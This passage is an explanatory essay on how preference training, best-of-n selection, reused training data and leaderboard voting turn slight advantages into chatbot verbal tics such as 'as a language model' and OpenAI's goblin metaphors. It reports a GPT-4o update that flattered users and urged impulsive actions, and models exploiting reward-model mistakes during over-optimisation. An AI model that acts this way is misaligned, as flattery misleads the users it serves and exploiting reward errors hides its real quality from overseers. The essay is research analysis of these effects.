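| 60% | 58 | 75% |

The 52.4% preference comes from Juzek and Ward's second experiment and may have been due to chance. If it was real, a preference that small could more than double a model's use of a word.

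How often the model uses the phrase depends on β as well as on the raters' preference. At a 55% win rate, the phrase ends up in 6% of answers if β is 1, in 74% if β is 0.05 and in 99.9% if β is 0.02. Only the ratio of reward to β affects the result, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A developer's β therefore means little unless we also know the scale of its rewards.

The example assumes that the rewards match the raters' true odds, but biases in real reward models often prevent this. It also assumes that training runs all the way to the solution, but developers may stop sooner. Finally, it assumes that the two answers differ only in the phrase. The same multiplier applies if they differ in other ways, as long as the phrase is equally common in good and bad answers, because the other differences then cancel out.

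Repeating the training, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, makes the effect larger. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference and raters keep choosing the phrase 55% of the time, its use rises from 5% to 28% after one round, 74% after two and 96% after three.

A phrase's final rate also depends on its starting rate. At a 60% win rate, a phrase that the reference model uses in 1 in 1,000 answers rises to about 1 in 20, but one that it uses in 1 in a million rises only to about 1 in 17,000.

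*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies why chatbots agree with users who are wrong, but it proves a result that applies to any behaviour. Optimisation makes a behaviour more common if the reference model's answers that contain it have a higher average value of exp(reward / β) than those that don't. A phrase can therefore spread even if it adds nothing to an answer's reward, as long as it tends to appear in answers that score highly for other reasons.

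Suppose half of the reference model's answers are thorough, and the phrase appears in 10% of the thorough answers and 2% of the brief ones, or 6% overall. The reward model gives 0.85 points for thoroughness and none for the phrase. With β at 0.1, the odds of a thorough answer grow almost 5,000-fold. Nearly all answers are then thorough, so the phrase appears in about 10% of them. A phrase can become more common this way because it accompanies a rewarded quality, but it would displace other openings in thorough answers only if the reward model also favoured the phrase itself.

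### A small test of the formula

An experiment with sentence structure shows how sharp the effect of a slight advantage can be. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. The model could phrase most events in two correct ways, one slightly shorter than the other, for instance because it left out an optional "that". The researchers deducted points for length and varied both the size of the deduction and β.

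With no penalty for diverging from the reference model, even the smallest deduction made the model drop "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it was trained on. With the penalty weight β set to 0.04, the model dropped "that" more gradually as the deduction grew. It also began dropping "that" in constructions that were not part of its training, such as "sure that".

When the researchers removed both the deduction and the penalty, different runs ended anywhere between 0% and 100% short versions. Both wordings earned the same reward and nothing held the model to its original mixture, so the outcome depended on chance. Training without a penalty can evidently produce a strong habit from no preference at all. Shapira and colleagues write that optimisation amplifies biases but does not create them, which is true of the exact solution with a penalty.

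Some developers train without this penalty. The final stage of reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, a family of open models, did not use one, although the rewards there came from automatic checks instead of raters.

### Keeping the best of several answers

A reward model can also shape a chatbot's output without reinforcement learning. In best-of-*n* selection, the chatbot writes *n* answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

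If a chatbot uses a phrase in 5% of its answers, the chance that at least one of 16 answers contains it is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. Suppose the phrase adds even a thousandth of a point to an answer's score, the answers otherwise score the same, and users see only the highest-scoring one. The phrase then appears in 56% of the answers that users see. With 64 answers to choose from, the figure is 96%.

Real answers also differ in quality, which weakens the effect considerably. Suppose these differences give the scores a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. A lead of 0.2 points then raises the phrase's share from 5% to only about 7% of the selected answers, because a better answer without the phrase usually beats a worse one with it.

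Shapira and colleagues show that choosing the highest-scoring of *n* samples multiplies an answer's probability by *n* × *s*ⁿ⁻¹, where *s* is the share of answers that score no higher. With 16 samples, an answer that scores above 90% of the others becomes about three times as likely as before, and a middling answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Whether a phrase spreads therefore depends on how common it is among the very best-scoring answers, even if it makes no difference to the average score.

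### A wrong score and a right one

OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's use of "as a language model" partly on over-optimisation. The best-known study of this problem is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which appeared weeks before ChatGPT. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced human raters with a large reward model, which they could consult as often as they liked. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a chatbot to score well on the smaller models. Those scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell, because the chatbot had begun to exploit the smaller models' mistakes. This happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* selection.

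In the worked example at the start of this section, the reward model predicts the raters' preferences correctly, yet a 60:40 preference still takes the phrase from 5% of answers to 75%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the chatbot almost entirely ignores what a minority of people prefer. If 51% of people prefer one answer and training has no penalty, the chatbot earns the most reward by giving that answer every time.

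The penalty prevents this extreme, but it doesn't ensure that the chatbot uses a phrase only as often as raters prefer it. Suppose the reference model uses a phrase in half its answers and raters prefer it 55% of the time. With β at 0.1, the trained model uses it in 88% of answers. With β at 1, it would match the raters' 55%, but only because the reference model started at half. If the reference model used the phrase in 5% of answers, the trained model would still use it rarely at that setting.

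Stopping training early is one possible remedy, and Xiao and colleagues infer from public statements that OpenAI has used it. They object that it leaves the training objective unchanged. Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers, and they prove that the optimal model then gives each answer as often as the reward model's scores imply people would choose it. In tests on two small models, a version of the method reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* also traces the loss of variety to the objective, which favours a narrow set of answers when the penalty is weak.

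Over-optimisation may therefore not fully explain ChatGPT's formula. The same habit could have developed if raters mildly preferred the formula and the reward model measured that preference accurately. Telling the two explanations apart would require OpenAI's reward model and its settings, which are not public.

### Do raters reward familiar text?

These calculations assume that raters prefer a phrase but don't explain why. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose typicality bias as a general source of such preferences. They argue that when two answers are equally correct, raters tend to choose the more familiar and predictable one. Psychologists have long found that people come to like things they have encountered before and more readily believe statements that are easy to read.

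As a stand-in for familiarity, Zhang and colleagues use the probability that a base model gives to the text. Their model of the reward, leaving out a noise term that cancels, is

reward = true quality + α × log(reference probability).

In the solution for RLHF, the second term merges with the reference probability:

new probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β).

Among answers of equal quality, only the first factor varies. Whenever α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, so common answers become more common and rare ones rarer. If this effect is strong enough, it causes mode collapse, in which a model's outputs narrow to a few likely answers or wordings.

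To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the more predictable answer was rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from the Llama 3.1 base model and 0.65 with those from the GLM 4.5 base model. An answer that was one standard deviation more predictable than the other was rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

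In four other collections, the more predictable answer won in 54% to 62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because the comparison did not control for correctness. Also, GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one collection, and another mixes human and AI judgements.

Zhang and colleagues fitted α = 0.57 to the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the sum. With β at 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06, so two equally good answers that the reference model writes 60% and 40% of the time would end up at roughly 61% and 39%. Putting 0.57 straight into the formula would mix the two scales and wrongly give an exponent of 6.7 and a split of 94% to 6%.

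The HelpSteer result therefore supports the direction of the effect much better than its size. A smaller β would increase the effect, but even at 0.01 the split reaches only about 65:35. The result may also have other causes, since predictable text may be clearer or better organised in ways that a correctness rating doesn't capture.

Typicality also does not easily explain how a rare phrase becomes common. If a phrase opens 5% of comparable answers, leaving it out is the typical choice. An exponent of 6.7 would reduce its frequency to about one answer in 370 million, and the milder exponent to just over 4%. The bias favours a phrase only when most comparable answers already contain it.

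The phrase "as a language model" was presumably rare in the text that base models learned from, so a preference for typical text could have favoured it only after demonstration training had made it common. The phrase may then be typical of the reference model, which was trained on the demonstrations, but still unusual in ordinary writing. The HelpSteer estimate concerns typicality in ordinary writing, because its probabilities came from base models. Raters who read the phrase all day might also come to find it familiar, but nobody seems to have tested this.

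Juzek and Ward's word counts raise the same difficulty. Their base model used "nuanced" less than once per million words, so a preference for predictable text should have kept the word rare.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, verbalized sampling, that requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. A request for one joke gets the most typical joke, but the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a range of jokes, which should be closer to the variety the base model learned.

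In one example, a model had to write a story that begins "Without a goodbye". When asked directly, it wrote three stories in which a woman named Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. With verbalized sampling, its stories were about a friend's curt email, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses behind his turntables.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in meaning as those from direct requests. When people rated how different pairs of outputs were on a four-point scale, the average rose from 1.90 with direct requests to 2.39 with the method for poems, and from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes. Asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 2.93, so the probabilities added little for jokes. They added more for poems, where a list without probabilities scored 2.07. The basic version of the method lowered quality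 somewhat in smaller models, while more elaborate versions improved it in larger ones.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same gap between describing and choosing. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. Told not to pick 42, it picked 37 about half the time. The researchers also gave GPT-4o target distributions, such as 70% A and 30% B. When it described the distribution in one reply, its error averaged 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it gave one choice per reply, the error was between 0.43 and 0.52, whatever advice the prompt included.

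The test closest to one on stock phrases concerns character names like Elara. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models. They had each model write a story with placeholders for the characters, then suggest several sets of names with probabilities. This method, called verbalized sampling, cut the chance that two characters picked from a model's stories shared a name by an average of 89%. Adding a running tally of names already used brought the reduction to 95%. The tally helps because verbalized sampling keeps no record from one request to the next, and a name becomes a cliché only across many stories. Banning a list of names worked less well, because the models then overused other names.

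None of this confirms that typicality bias caused the narrowing, because a prompt that draws out a model's unused variety should help whether raters, example answers or the optimisation itself suppressed it.

### Which stage of training narrows the answers

Some open models have a published copy from each training stage, so researchers can measure at which stage variety is lost. Zhang and colleagues measured variety in poems by Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared two versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) used stories by two sizes of the earlier OLMo 2. The studies used different measures, so the table only allows comparison between the two stages within a row.

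| Model | Lost in demonstration training | Lost in DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B | 54% | 22% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 62% | 4% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 38% | 23% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 42% | 21% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 15% | 26% |

Demonstration training, which comes before any training on comparisons between answers, accounts for the larger loss in four of the five rows. The two versions of Olmo 3 went through the same sequence of methods with different data. Think learned from the reasoning of only two other models, while Instruct learned from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data largely determine where the loss occurs, but the comparison doesn't fully isolate their effect, because Instruct's demonstration training started where Think's ended. The DPO pairs came from automatic methods and AI judges, so these rows can't show what effect human raters' choices would have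 had.

Jang and colleagues found that OLMo 2 became worse at producing a requested mixture of answers with each stage of training. Its error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on demonstrations, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. A Mistral model whose developer describes only demonstration training had the same problem. Preference training therefore adds to the narrowing but isn't necessary for it.

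Some of the narrowing may begin even earlier, before a model is trained as an assistant. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked base models, which have had no such training, to complete a metaphor about time. The completions varied until the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front. Llama 3.1 then called time a river in 87% of its answers.

They then trained the same base model on about 1,000 examples, including one metaphor for each of five subjects. When the example used the model's already favoured image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of its later metaphors. When the example was outlandish, such as "Time is a sandwich", the model never repeated it. The model began using the sandwich metaphor only when the training data included five to seven copies. Fortier and colleagues conclude that training amplifies existing patterns far more easily than it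 introduces new ones, though their result shows that a few repeated examples can introduce one. Schulman's "something like 30" examples of ChatGPT disclaiming an ability would have exceeded that number, if they were worded alike.

Demonstration training doesn't have to narrow the range of a model's answers, because a model can learn variety from varied examples. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four chatbots on people's answers to three large surveys. Before this training, three of them repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the human respondents matched one another. With enough training data, all four came close to the human rate.

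A loss of variety is also different from a stock phrase. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's answers to the same prompt became much more alike in meaning, while their wording stayed as varied or became more so. For stories, the measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. These measures compare answers to a single prompt, so they would hardly register a phrase that appears once in each answer to thousands of different prompts. The figures in the table show where models' answers become less varied in meaning, and are only indirect evidence of where models pick up stock phrases.

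### Rare wording in the newest models

Clark and colleagues collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models and looked for features that make text harder to read. They found in October 2026 that all nine of the frontier and near-frontier models used more rare word sequences than human writers did. These models also more often paired lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail". This is close to the opposite of what we would expect if raters' taste for the familiar were the main force on a chatbot's style. In that case, the most heavily trained models should write the most predictable prose.

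The human texts were an imperfect match because they included film and television subtitles in place of chat. As a second check, the researchers translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but replaces unusual wording with more common phrases. For most of the newer models, the original sentences contained more pairs of neighbouring words that never occurred in the human texts than the back-translated versions did. The difference was small or absent for Llama and for Olmo's base model. Within the Olmo family, it grew from the base model to the chatbot and was largest in the version trained to reason.

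This is only an indirect test of typicality bias, because Zhang and colleagues' account concerns text that is probable under a reference model, whereas Clark and colleagues measured rarity in human writing. Text that is rare in human writing can be common for a model. One such sequence, from the sentence "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original", turned up four times in a single coding conversation with Claude Opus 5.

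Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on tasks with checkable answers, where a model is rewarded for being right and gains from using fewer words. Human raters have tended to reward longer answers, so their choices are unlikely to have pushed models to compress. The experiment with "that" shows that a length penalty can produce such habits, but not that it did so in commercial models, whose training the researchers couldn't observe. The trend can also reverse, as when Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of these difficult features.

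If they are right, some of the habits models had in 2026 began without human raters. Optimisation would still turn a slight advantage into a habit in the same way, but the advantage would come from saving a few words instead of winning a few extra votes.

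## How wording carries over into later models

When developers build a new chatbot, they often use answers from earlier models as examples, collect web text, some of it written by chatbots, and ask users which of two finished versions they prefer. Any of these practices can carry a stock phrase into the new model, even if no rater judged the phrase itself.

### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented case is the word "goblin" in OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. After users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the check to include that word. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin"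 by 52%. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, and the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and this time OpenAI looked at which conversations they appeared in. ChatGPT let users pick a personality. One of these, Nerdy, used a hidden prompt that told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as other ChatGPT answers.

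A playful prompt explains some of that gap, but it doesn't explain why mentions of goblins increased from one release to the next. OpenAI suspected the cause was in training. During reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to the same task, so OpenAI could compare the answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with those that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

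If the words had made no difference, the figure should have been near 50%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the advantage. Answers that mention goblins may also be more playful overall, so the reward could have been correctly measuring playfulness rather than favoring the word itself. Replacing "goblin" with a duller noun and scoring the same answers again would separate these explanations. OpenAI doesn't report such a test, though it concludes that it had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures.

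OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. It then tracked the words through training with and without the prompt, and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion. For example, if goblins went from 1% to 3% of Nerdy answers, they might go from 0.01% to 0.03% of other answers. They would still be much more common in Nerdy answers, but would have tripled for everyone else too. The same network writes both kinds of answer, and OpenAI points out that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a behaviour stays in the setting where it was rewarded.

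The company then describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, and some rewarded answers contain the tic. The model writes more answers like them, some of which go into a later round of demonstration training, and the model becomes more likely to use the tic. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the demonstration data for GPT-5.5. It also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

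Reusing model answers in this way is routine. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's demonstrations as ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". But finding mentions of goblins in the training data doesn't show how much those examples contributed to the later model's wording. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without them, and it reports no such comparison.

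OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and the creatures became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also filtered creature words out of its training data and removed the reward that favoured them. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had.

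Employees noticed the model's references to goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the company added an instruction to the agent's prompt. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice and banned mentions of goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction suppresses the tendency without removing it from the model. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the instruction, for programmers who want those references.

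The case is good evidence that a reward for a general style can favour a particular word, and that the word can then spread well beyond the setting OpenAI meant to change. It isn't evidence that any rater liked goblins, because OpenAI doesn't say how it built the Nerdy reward. OpenAI may have trained a reward model on human comparisons, or given an AI judge a description of the personality.

### Words that come along with a reward

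Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula for what training does to a property it doesn't target. Let *s* be 1 if an answer contains "goblin" and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

change in the share of answers with "goblin" = Cov(ω, *s*).

The covariance is positive if answers with the word gain more probability, on average, than answers without it. Biologists call this the Price equation, which describes how a trait's average changes under natural selection. Soubki and colleagues compare a chatbot's stray habits to the half-metre tail feathers of the male widowbird, which help the bird win mates but don't help it survive.

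To test the formula, they trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The share of correct hints in training varied between runs, from 10% to 90%. When at least half the hints were right, the trained models followed almost every hint in a later test where all the hints were wrong. A random guess among four options is right only 25% of the time, so a hint that is right half the time is a useful clue, and the models learned to follow it.

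The changes the formula predicted closely matched those the researchers measured. This isn't very surprising, because the equation is true of any change in probabilities, whatever caused it. For the same reason, it doesn't explain why goblins appeared without the Nerdy prompt, for example. The equation is more useful for monitoring, because a developer with two saved copies of a model can use it to estimate, for any word on a list, whether the latest training step made that word more common.

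### Learning from another company's chatbot

Once ChatGPT was available, other developers could use it as a cheap source of example answers. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Hugging Face describe training Mistral 7B, a small open model, on UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million conversations generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The resulting chatbot picked up a tendency to open its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked "How do I clean my car?"

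This disclaimer resembles the "as a language model" formula, though the words differ. No rater on the project had chosen it, because the project used no human judgements. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have given the same disclaimer when answering practical questions, or the new model may have extended it to questions where GPT-3.5 Turbo would have left it out. Tunstall and colleagues filtered out the unwanted answers and made other cuts to focus on helpfulness, which left about 200,000 conversations, or 14% of the original collection. They don't say how many they removed because of disclaimers.

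The next stage of Zephyr's training also relied on an OpenAI model. For each of 64,000 prompts, GPT-4 rated answers from four different models. The answer with the highest average rating became the winner of a pair, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the loser. If GPT-4 gives higher ratings to certain wordings, this process can make Zephyr more likely to use them, even when another company's model wrote the answers.

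The clearest measurements of the formula come from *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026), which counts how often "as an AI language model" appears in four bodies of text. The Pile is an English collection from before chatbot conversations were widely available, and Dolma is a later one that includes some. The other two are the example answers and the preference data used to train OLMo 2, an open model.

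| Text | Uses of the phrase per billion tokens |
|---|---|
| The Pile | 0 |
| Dolma | 0.28 |
| OLMo 2's example answers | 2,664 |
| OLMo 2's preference data | 4,907 |

The phrase was about 9,500 times as common in the example answers as in Dolma. The counts don't show whether a person or another chatbot wrote those answers, but whoever assembled the collection kept them.

Šekrst then gave the smallest OLMo 2 model, with about a billion parameters, the same prompts after each stage of training. Most of the prompts concerned whether a machine has feelings or experiences. The base model described itself as an AI in 1.8% of its continuations. This rose to 31.1% after demonstration training, 33.5% after DPO, and 33.8% in the finished model.

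If raters' choices made a phrase popular, it should become much more common during the preference stage. For OLMo 2, nearly all of the increase came earlier, when the model learned to imitate examples. That doesn't settle what happened with ChatGPT in 2022, because its trainers had no earlier ChatGPT to copy from. By the time OLMo 2 appeared, the phrase was already in circulation, so a model could learn it from examples without any input from raters.

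When prompts asked directly about the model's inner life, DPO reduced the share of answers claiming to have one from 25.2% to 12.4%. Yet the model described itself as an AI about as often as before, even though that stock phrase was most concentrated in the preference data. Perhaps the phrase appeared about equally often in winning and losing answers, in which case DPO would have had little effect on it. A count over the whole collection can't show whether it did.

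The habit also depended on the format of the conversation. Chatbots receive text with hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. When Šekrst removed these markers, the model from the demonstration stage described itself as an AI in only 7.1% of its continuations. It had learned to talk this way when the format marked the speaker as an assistant. All these results come from one small model, and Dolma only approximates the text that OLMo 2's developers used.

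Developers still have to filter the phrase "As an AI language model..." out of text that models write for training. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) includes the instructions for an AI filter that checks user messages invented by a model. That model sometimes stopped playing the user and began talking as itself, and the instructions give the phrase as the first example of this fault. The filter has to keep messages in which the user quotes the phrase or asks the chatbot not to use it, which suggests that realistic user messages include complaints about it.

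### From chatbots to the web and back

Chatbot text also reaches new models through the web. Know Your Meme's *As an AI Language Model* traces the phrase through 2023. In April, someone searched Amazon for it and found it in product reviews and descriptions. Days later, The Verge published a similar search of Twitter. In August, another user found it in research papers on Google Scholar. In each case, a person had apparently pasted in a chatbot's answer without reading the first line. People also repeated the phrase on purpose in jokes about ChatGPT, so it would have become more common online even without chatbot spam.

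The Hindu reports that in December of that year Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, refused a request by citing "OpenAI's use case policy", although OpenAI had nothing to do with it. Some users accused xAI of training Grok on OpenAI's code. Igor Babuschkin, who worked on Grok, said that the web was full of ChatGPT's outputs and that xAI had accidentally picked some of them up in its training data. The accusation gave him a reason to prefer an innocent explanation, but ChatGPT's answers were certainly on the web by then.

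Šekrst's results suggest that web text is only part of the explanation. Šekrst had expected base models to pick up the disclaimer from web text that contained it. OLMo 2 was trained on four trillion tokens of such text, but disclaiming feelings never became its natural way to continue the formula. When the base model did write as an AI in the first person, 74% of the cases came from prompts asking it to continue a story about a chatbot. It had learned to write a chatbot as a character, but it didn't write that way by default.

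Demonstration training could then turn the character into the default. Teaching a model to answer as an AI assistant may bring out sentences that assistants used in its earlier training text, even if the developer's own examples don't include them. This is consistent with Fortier and colleagues' experiment, in which "Sure! Happy to help." was enough to change a base model's metaphors. Nobody outside xAI can check whether this happened with Grok. Web text from 2023 onwards may also contain the formula much more often than Dolma does, in which case the web alone could have a stronger effect.

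### Voting for a whole model

Developers also compare complete versions of a chatbot and release the one that people like best. Voters judge each version as a whole, so the released version keeps all of its habits, including phrases that no voter noticed or would have chosen.

Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, gave companies a way to do this before a launch. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few large developers could test many versions there privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.)

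The best of many scores tends to overstate a version's quality, even if all the versions are equally good. If chance moves each version's score up or down by about ten points, the highest of 27 scores will typically be about 20 points above the true value. If the versions also differ in tone, the winner will tend to have the tone that voters like. Training on the votes has a similar effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made from arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

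Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, but the version on the arena was an experimental one, and users noticed that the two sounded different. The arena's organisers had published the experimental version's answers. Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the public version and had their AI annotator compare each pair of answers, using the strength score that runs from −1 to 1.

The arena version scored 0.97 for verbosity, meaning it gave the wordier answer at least 97% of the time. It scored 0.96 for bold and italic text, 0.95 for enthusiasm, 0.95 for engaging with the user, and 0.94 for personal pronouns such as "I" and "you". It was less formal (−0.37). The two versions admitted limitations almost equally often (−0.03).

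Arena voters tend to reward long, heavily formatted answers, so the experimental version looks like a model made to win there. But this comparison can't show how Meta produced it, or whether it was one of the 27. Meta released the plainer version to the public, so the style did not carry over in this case. The episode does show that two versions of one model can differ greatly in style, and so a vote between versions can have a large effect on how a model writes.

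### Taking style out of the rankings

Chatbot Arena's organisers had already tried to correct for style. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), they took the Bradley–Terry formula that turns votes into rankings and added terms for length, headers, lists and bold type:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference).

Each feature has its own γ, and the fitting procedure estimates them together with the models' strengths. For length, the style difference is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), rescaled. Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra tokens count for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but almost nothing between answers of 500 and 520.

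Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. When the organisers left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent taste for lists was therefore a taste for longer answers, which tend to contain them. Several models changed places once the organisers took length and formatting into account:

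| Model | Ordinary rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

Three of these models had shared sixth place in the ordinary ranking but ended up as many as 14 places apart. A company using the ordinary ranking to choose what to release would have had little reason to prefer Claude 3.5 Sonnet's style to Grok-2 mini's.

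In April 2025, LMArena (now Arena) also examined tone and emojis. For *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a Gemini model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. One very positive answer, about who owned a certain Doberman, begins "A very specific and delightful question!" Openings like that can easily become stock phrases because they fit almost any question.

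When the ranking accounted for tone and emojis, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell and Claude 3.7 rose. But the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. Enthusiastic answers often win partly because they are also long and heavily formatted.

LMSYS suggested that the same method could include words associated with refusals, so "as a language model" could have had its own coefficient, but the posts don't report one. Like other studies of existing votes, the method finds only correlations, so the correction may take away credit that a model deserved for a longer or warmer answer. Even a perfect correction would change only the ranking, not the votes, so a developer who trains directly on the votes still teaches the chatbot what voters reward.

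### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how user ratings can affect both a model's training and the decision to release it. The company finished rolling out the update on April 25, and it made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI had made several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Each rating applies to one answer and doesn't compare it with another. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that it can favour agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't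 say how much the ratings contributed. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared it with the existing version using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and data on how people used the model. These users seemed to like the update. The company's other evaluations generally looked good too, but none of those it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

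The user test was poorly suited to catching the problem. If people give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, training on thumbs-ups makes a model more agreeable, and the model then scores higher on a test that counts thumbs-ups. The expert testers had a better chance of noticing because they were judging the model's manner, not just whether an answer pleased them. OpenAI has since committed to letting such impressions block a launch, even when the user tests look good.

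OpenAI changed the hidden prompt on the Sunday night. The next day, it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could repair the model quickly because it had a recent version without the fault. Mentions of goblins, however, increased gradually over several generations of models, and by the time OpenAI found the cause, the next model was already in training.

### When both answers contain the phrase

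A phrase can also become so common that comparisons no longer affect its use. Raters can judge a phrase only in pairs where one answer has it and the other doesn't. If both answers come from a model that uses the phrase in a share *r* of its answers, such pairs make up 2*r*(1 − *r*) of the total.

| Share of answers with the phrase | Pairs in which only one answer has it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
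| 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0% |

Biologists call the situation in the last row fixation. It occurs when one variant of a gene has replaced all the others in a population, leaving no variation for selection to act on.

The formula from Soubki and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. If a share *T* of answers contains the phrase, the covariance works out as

change in *T* = *T*(1 − *T*) × (average ω with the phrase − average ω without it).

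The product *T*(1 − *T*) is zero when no answer has the phrase and also when every answer has it. Soubki and colleagues point out that training can't change how common a trait is if no answer displays it. The same algebra implies that this is also true if every answer displays it, but nobody seems to have tested that deduction on a chatbot's stock phrases.

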